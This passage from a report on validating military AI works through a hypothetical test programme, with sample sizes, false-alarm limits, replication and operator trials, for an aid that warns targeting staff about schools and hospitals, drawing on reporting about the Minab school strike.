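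A drone defence crew usually learns quickly whether it stopped a drone, but a unit that bombs the wrong car may never find out, and it is not reassuring that the three officials didn't know about monitoring. The example also counts all lives equally, although a faster system often protects soldiers on its own side and its errors may kill civilians who had no say in the risk. Because every copy of a model has the same fault, a rapid rollout can spread a mistake across a whole force before the first unit reports it.

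Critics also dispute that testing is the main cause of delay. GAO says late tests often expose problems that began with unrealistic plans. It recommends involving testers from the start and testing in repeated cycles, which should find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. On this view, soldiers will adopt a tool faster if they know when to trust it.

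The two sides disagree less than they appear to. CSIS wants the experiments to start in training and exercises, in places the United States controls, with systematic evaluation of how the systems fail, and critics of hasty fielding could support that. The argument for speed is persuasive when failures are quick to notice and easy to reverse, as with a tool that plans supply routes, but it is much weaker for software that identifies people and vehicles as targets.

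### Britain, NATO and DARPA

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises its standard for human control as "appropriate human oversight". The directive makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for how their organisation uses AI. Britain also has a long tradition of safety cases for military equipment, so a British team can use one to set out its claim, evidence and any open defeaters. But the Nimrod had a safety case too, so having one helps only if someone examines its contents.

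NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. Like the Pentagon's principles, they call for AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. In effect, claims about a system must be limited to those uses. NATO has been developing a certification standard to help its members apply the principles. However, members buy most of their weapons themselves, so each government still decides how much evidence is enough.

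DARPA is funding research on problems that the rules leave open. Its AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, including in untested cases. Success would give AI engineers something closer to the theory that reactor engineers use to extrapolate from a scale model. Another programme, SABER, aims to build a team of experts who can test battlefield AI with attacks such as poisoned data and deceptive objects. Teams could count how many attacks succeed and calculate an upper bound on the success rate, as in the example with 29 attackers. Even good results from these programmes wouldn't oblige a weapons programme to use the methods.

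### Requirements and practice compared

The table compares the US rules with the public record. Classified programmes may do more.

| Part of a validated claim | US rules | Practice on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow claim | Required: AI must have explicit, well-defined uses | Practised for the F-16's collision-avoidance system; no complete example for AI targeting |
| Criteria set in advance | Partly required: major programmes need an approved test plan, but the AI rules set no pass marks | Practised in DARPA's contests; no public criteria for Maven |
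| Adequate numbers | Absent: "sufficient confidence" has no figure attached | Absent: accounts of the Air Force's DASH experiments omit the number of operators |
| Valid simulation | Required, with a tolerance that each programme sets | Practised in part: Air Combat Evolution moved from simulation to real flight in stages |
| Operator tests | Required, but without a miss rate | Practised in part: DASH compared crews with and without AI tools |
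| Independent replication | Absent: one independent operational test is enough | Absent |
| Withdrawal rule | Partly required: programmes need triggers for new tests, but no error rate ends a system's use | Unclear: three of GAO's ten officials did not know whether monitoring would continue |

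## A research programme worked through with numbers

Suppose a team builds an aid that warns targeting staff when a proposed location may be a school or hospital. The aid and its test results are invented, but the problem is real. US Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the girls' school in Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The article gives no figures for how often the software succeeds.

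### From the design argument to the claim

The team's design argument starts from the fact that targeting databases go out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the target database. The invented aid uses a recent satellite image instead of the database, so it should detect a school that the database lists as a barracks, and staff should then take the school off the target list.

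The last step is plausible. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said the Minab site would have been removed from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. But the argument also assumes that the image is recent, that the building looks like a school from above, that the aid recognises it and that staff heed the warning. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that some Central Command staff had similarly assumed Maven would detect outdated intelligence.

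The narrow claim, made at 95% confidence, is that version 2.0 of the aid misses at most 2% of schools and hospitals in dry lowland towns when given daylight images from satellite sensor A that are no more than 30 days old. The team limits the age of the images because those used for Minab were reportedly seven years old. The team also wants to use the aid in hill villages, so it makes a second claim for that region type and tests it separately.

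The region type matters because real school detectors miss more schools in some countries than in others. Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024), in *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, trained detectors for ten African countries to help UNICEF find schools that lack internet access. The detectors missed 0.3% of schools in Senegal, 7.8% in Namibia, and more than 2% in five of the ten countries. A detector can miss far more when it is moved to a new country. *Signal from Space* (Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector trained in the United States found only 47% of the marked schools in test images from Lesotho, but 95% after retraining on 200 local images.

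### Two test plans

By the zero-failure rule, the smallest test that could support the 2% claim is 149 schools and hospitals with no misses. The team could instead test 313 and allow two misses.

| Plan | Chance of passing if the aid misses 2% | If it misses 0.5% | If it misses 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in 149 sites | Just under 5% | 47% | 74% |
| At most 2 misses in 313 sites | Just under 5% | 79% | 97% |

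The first plan would reject an aid four times better than it needs to be more than half the time.

The team chooses the plan with 313 sites, which allows some failures, because verified schools and hospitals are expensive to find and a good aid that failed the zero-failure plan would need a fresh set for another try. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, prefer to allow no failures when testing is cheap, because a tolerated failure could be a real error or just a bad item in the test set. The team therefore asks outsiders to check every label before the test.

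Two teams will each test the aid in two types of region, so it has to pass four tests. Together, these require 1,252 verified schools and hospitals. An aid that misses 0.5% of sites has only a 39% chance of passing all four tests, while one that misses 0.2% has a 90% chance. The developers should therefore keep improving the aid until exploratory tests suggest that its miss rate is well below the limit.

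Under the plan, 12 or more misses in 313 count as a failure, because the team can then be 95% confident that the true rate is above 2%. Anything from 3 to 11 is unclear. The team decides not to plan for one repeat after an unclear result, because each test would then need 359 sites to keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, and it doesn't have enough sites.

### A limit on false alarms

An aid that warned about every location would never miss a school, so the team also requires the aid to warn about no more than 5% of locations that are neither schools nor hospitals.

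Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when schools and hospitals are rare. If they make up 1 in 100 proposed locations, 1,000 proposals include 10 of them and produce about 50 false alarms, so roughly one warning in six is correct. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, it would be one in 21. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a paper on a system that listens for hidden road hazards, takes a similar approach. It first sets a tolerable limit on false alarms, then maximises true warnings within that limit. A limit of 1% per short stretch of audio still came to 58 false alarms an hour, although that estimate rests on about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

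People often stop responding to a system that is usually wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3% of one hospital system's medication alerts were clinically appropriate, and suggests that doctors dismissed some of the appropriate ones out of habit. But Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite simulator studies in which warnings helped drivers brake sooner even when more than 20% were false alarms. The 5% limit is therefore only a starting point, and the operator trial has to show whether staff can work with it.

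To test the limit, each team runs the aid on 1,000 other locations in each region type and allows at most 38 false alarms. An aid with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 3% passes about 94% of the time.

The aid gives each location a score and warns if the score is above a threshold. The developers have to set that threshold before the sealed test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, who studied software that estimates shoppers' ages, set their threshold after the test, at the level where no under-18 passed. In one simulation with 600 minors, a single bad estimate raised the threshold to almost 27 years, and the software wrongly stopped 29% of adults. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make a system look more reliable than it is.

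The two limits are hard to meet together. Tingzon and colleagues' published figures imply false-alarm rates of about 1.5% to 7%, and their detectors would have met both limits in only four of the ten countries.

### Choosing the sites

The mix of sites in a test set can decide the result. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would report 94% accuracy using mostly cat pictures, but 86% using mostly dog pictures. If the warning aid misses 1% of schools and 6% of hospitals, it misses 1.5% of sites in a test set of 90% schools and 10% hospitals, but 3.5% in a set split evenly between them. The plan has to match the mix in the region and should also report hospitals separately.

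The team also can't drop the difficult cases. Tingzon and colleagues removed images in which they couldn't tell the school from the buildings around it, and Elmimouni, Fourati and Alouini kept only visually unambiguous schools in their test set (*Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning*, 2026). That is reasonable for mapping research, but targeting staff can't know in advance which schools are ambiguous. If more than 2% of schools operate in ordinary houses, an aid that uses only images probably can't meet the claim, and the developers may have to add other sources, such as business listings. According to Albergotti, a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school.

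Official registers are a convenient source of sites but leave many out. Only about 7,000 of Kenya's estimated 33,000 schools have recorded coordinates, and Tingzon and colleagues say that unmapped schools are often in rural areas. Unmapped schools are also the most likely to be missing from a targeting database, so the teams need to find some of them by other means.

### The stages

The whole programme has six stages. An independent custodian holds the plans and the sealed sites.

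| Stage | Evidence required | Claim then allowed | If it fails | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument review | Outside reviewers find no serious doubt that the planned tests would leave open | The aid should help staff notice schools and hospitals (a design argument) | Redesign the aid or stop | Add a test that addresses the doubt |
| Exploratory tests | At most 1 miss in 500 sites that the developers did not use for training | The aid is ready for a sealed test | Improve the aid | Try more sites |
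| Sealed confirmatory test | In each region type, at most 2 misses in 313 sites and 38 false alarms in 1,000 other locations | The narrow claim, marked "one team", for each region type that passed | Make no claim there; a new version returns to exploratory tests | Make no claim there |
| Replication | A second team gets results within the same limits, using its own sites, images and labels | The narrow claim, marked "two teams" | Withdraw the claim for that region type and look for the cause | Keep the "one team" wording and don't proceed there |
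| Operator trial | Staff dismiss at most 11 of 400 correct warnings, and leave fewer schools and hospitals on the list than staff without the aid | Trained staff act on at least 95% of correct warnings, and the aid helps them | Keep the claim about the aid alone; change the warning or the procedure | Don't field the aid; plan a larger trial |
| Limited use with monitoring | At one headquarters, the aid misses fewer than 3 of 100 planted sites each month for six months | The aid still meets its limits at this headquarters; others may apply to use it | Stop relying on the aid and check every location by hand | Extend the period without widening the use |

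In the operator trial, 80 staff work with the aid and 80 without it. Each reviews 500 locations, five of which are schools or hospitals that the aid detects. At a minute per location, each group needs about 670 hours. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 correct warnings provide about as much statistical information as 286 independent ones. If the aid misses 2% of sites and staff dismiss 5% of correct warnings, 6.9% of schools and hospitals stay on the list, so a commander shouldn't read the 2% as the risk for the whole process.

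Monitoring relies on planted sites because random checks would find too few misses. If the aid missed 2% of schools and hospitals, 1,000 proposed locations would contain an average of 0.2 missed sites. With 100 planted sites a month, an aid that misses 0.5% has a 1.4% chance of missing three or more, and one that misses 5% has an 88% chance. The images have to be new each month because a frozen aid will normally give the same answer to the same image.

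### Both teams pass

In the first possible outcome, the first team records 1 miss in lowland towns and 2 in hill villages, the second team records 2 and 0, and every false-alarm count is below 38. The programme may now say:

> In daylight images from sensor A that are no more than 30 days old, version 2.0 of the aid misses at most 2% of schools and hospitals and wrongly warns about at most 5% of other locations. Two teams using separate sites confirmed both limits, at 95% confidence, in dry lowland towns and in hill villages. This claim covers the aid alone, not how staff respond to it. It expires after 12 months, or sooner if the aid or the sensor changes.

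An aid that really missed 2% of sites in one region type would pass both teams' tests there about once in 400 attempts, provided the tests don't share a flaw. The teams can report their combined count for lowland towns, 3 misses in 626, which would support a limit of about 1.2%. But the claim uses 2%, because that is the limit they planned to test. Nobody has tested the aid with staff, so they still can't use it on real targets.

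### The replication fails in one region type

Now suppose that the second team gets the same result in lowland towns but records 17 misses in 313 sites in hill villages. An aid that met the 2% limit would do that badly less than once in 1,000 tests. The wording becomes:

> In daylight images of dry lowland towns taken by sensor A within the past 30 days, version 2.0 of the aid misses at most 2% of schools and hospitals and wrongly warns about at most 5% of other locations. Two teams using separate sites confirmed both limits at 95% confidence. We make no claim about hill villages, where one team found 2 misses in 313 sites and another found 17 in 313. The claim covers the aid alone and expires after 12 months, or sooner if the aid or the sensor changes.

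The teams compare their sites and find that the first team took its villages from the national register, while the second also searched for unregistered schools, many of them in converted houses. The claim might hold if limited to registered schools, but it would then be of little use to staff, who most need a warning about schools missing from the records.

The aid should also show staff when a location is outside its tested range. If it displayed nothing in hill villages, staff might take that to mean a building was not a school. A message such as "not assessed" avoids this, and staff then check the location by hand.

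### The aid passes but staff ignore it

In the third outcome, both teams pass the aid in both region types, but staff in the operator trial dismiss 136 of its 400 correct warnings. The group without the aid leaves 144 of the same 400 sites on the list. The difference, 34% against 36%, is well within what chance could produce. The programme may say:

> In daylight images from sensor A that are no more than 30 days old, version 2.0 of the aid misses at most 2% of schools and hospitals and wrongly warns about at most 5% of other locations. Two teams using separate sites confirmed both limits at 95% confidence in dry lowland towns and hill villages. However, 80 trained staff dismissed 34% of its correct warnings, and the trial did not show that the aid reduces the number of schools and hospitals left on target lists. The claim expires after 12 months, or sooner if the aid or the sensor changes.

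Hospitals have had similar results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 randomised trials, and about three-quarters favoured the AI. Among systems that predict problems or advise doctors, those with neutral or mixed results often interrupted staff with alerts. One of these systems found many more possible missing diagnoses than usual practice did, but doctors accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care didn't measurably improve.

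The developers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but this would also increase misses and require new sealed tests. Changing what happens after a warning may be the better option. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found that the systems with real clinical benefits linked their output to a specific action that staff could take at once. For the warning aid, a rule could require a second person to compare old and new images before a flagged location can go to a commander. The aid would stay the same, so the sealed results would still apply and only the operator trial would need repeating.

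*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* gives some reason to think this could work, because it reports better outcomes where staff complied more with a hospital AI's alerts. But that trial wasn't randomised, so the staff who followed the alerts may have given better care in other ways. The second person might also approve flagged locations without looking closely, so the new rule needs its own trial.

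### What the finished programme would not show

Even if the aid passed every stage, the programme would have no evidence about how well it works on images taken at night. An infrared sensor doesn't show painted walls or playground markings. A daylight satellite image could still help before a night attack, but it wouldn't show who was in the building after dark.

The results also wouldn't cover deliberate concealment. Hospital staff who feared an attack might move patients into a warehouse, and an army might paint a barracks to look like a school. The second team's converted houses were hard to recognise, but nobody had disguised them to fool the aid.

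Version 2.1 would start without a validated claim, even if the developers called it a small improvement. The dozens of changes to Maven in the months after Minab suggest how soon such a version could arrive.

The programme also could not show that a strike was lawful. According to Free Press Journal, a UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime, and a miss rate could not settle that question. A building that is neither a school nor a hospital may still be full of civilians, and the aid would correctly give no warning for it.
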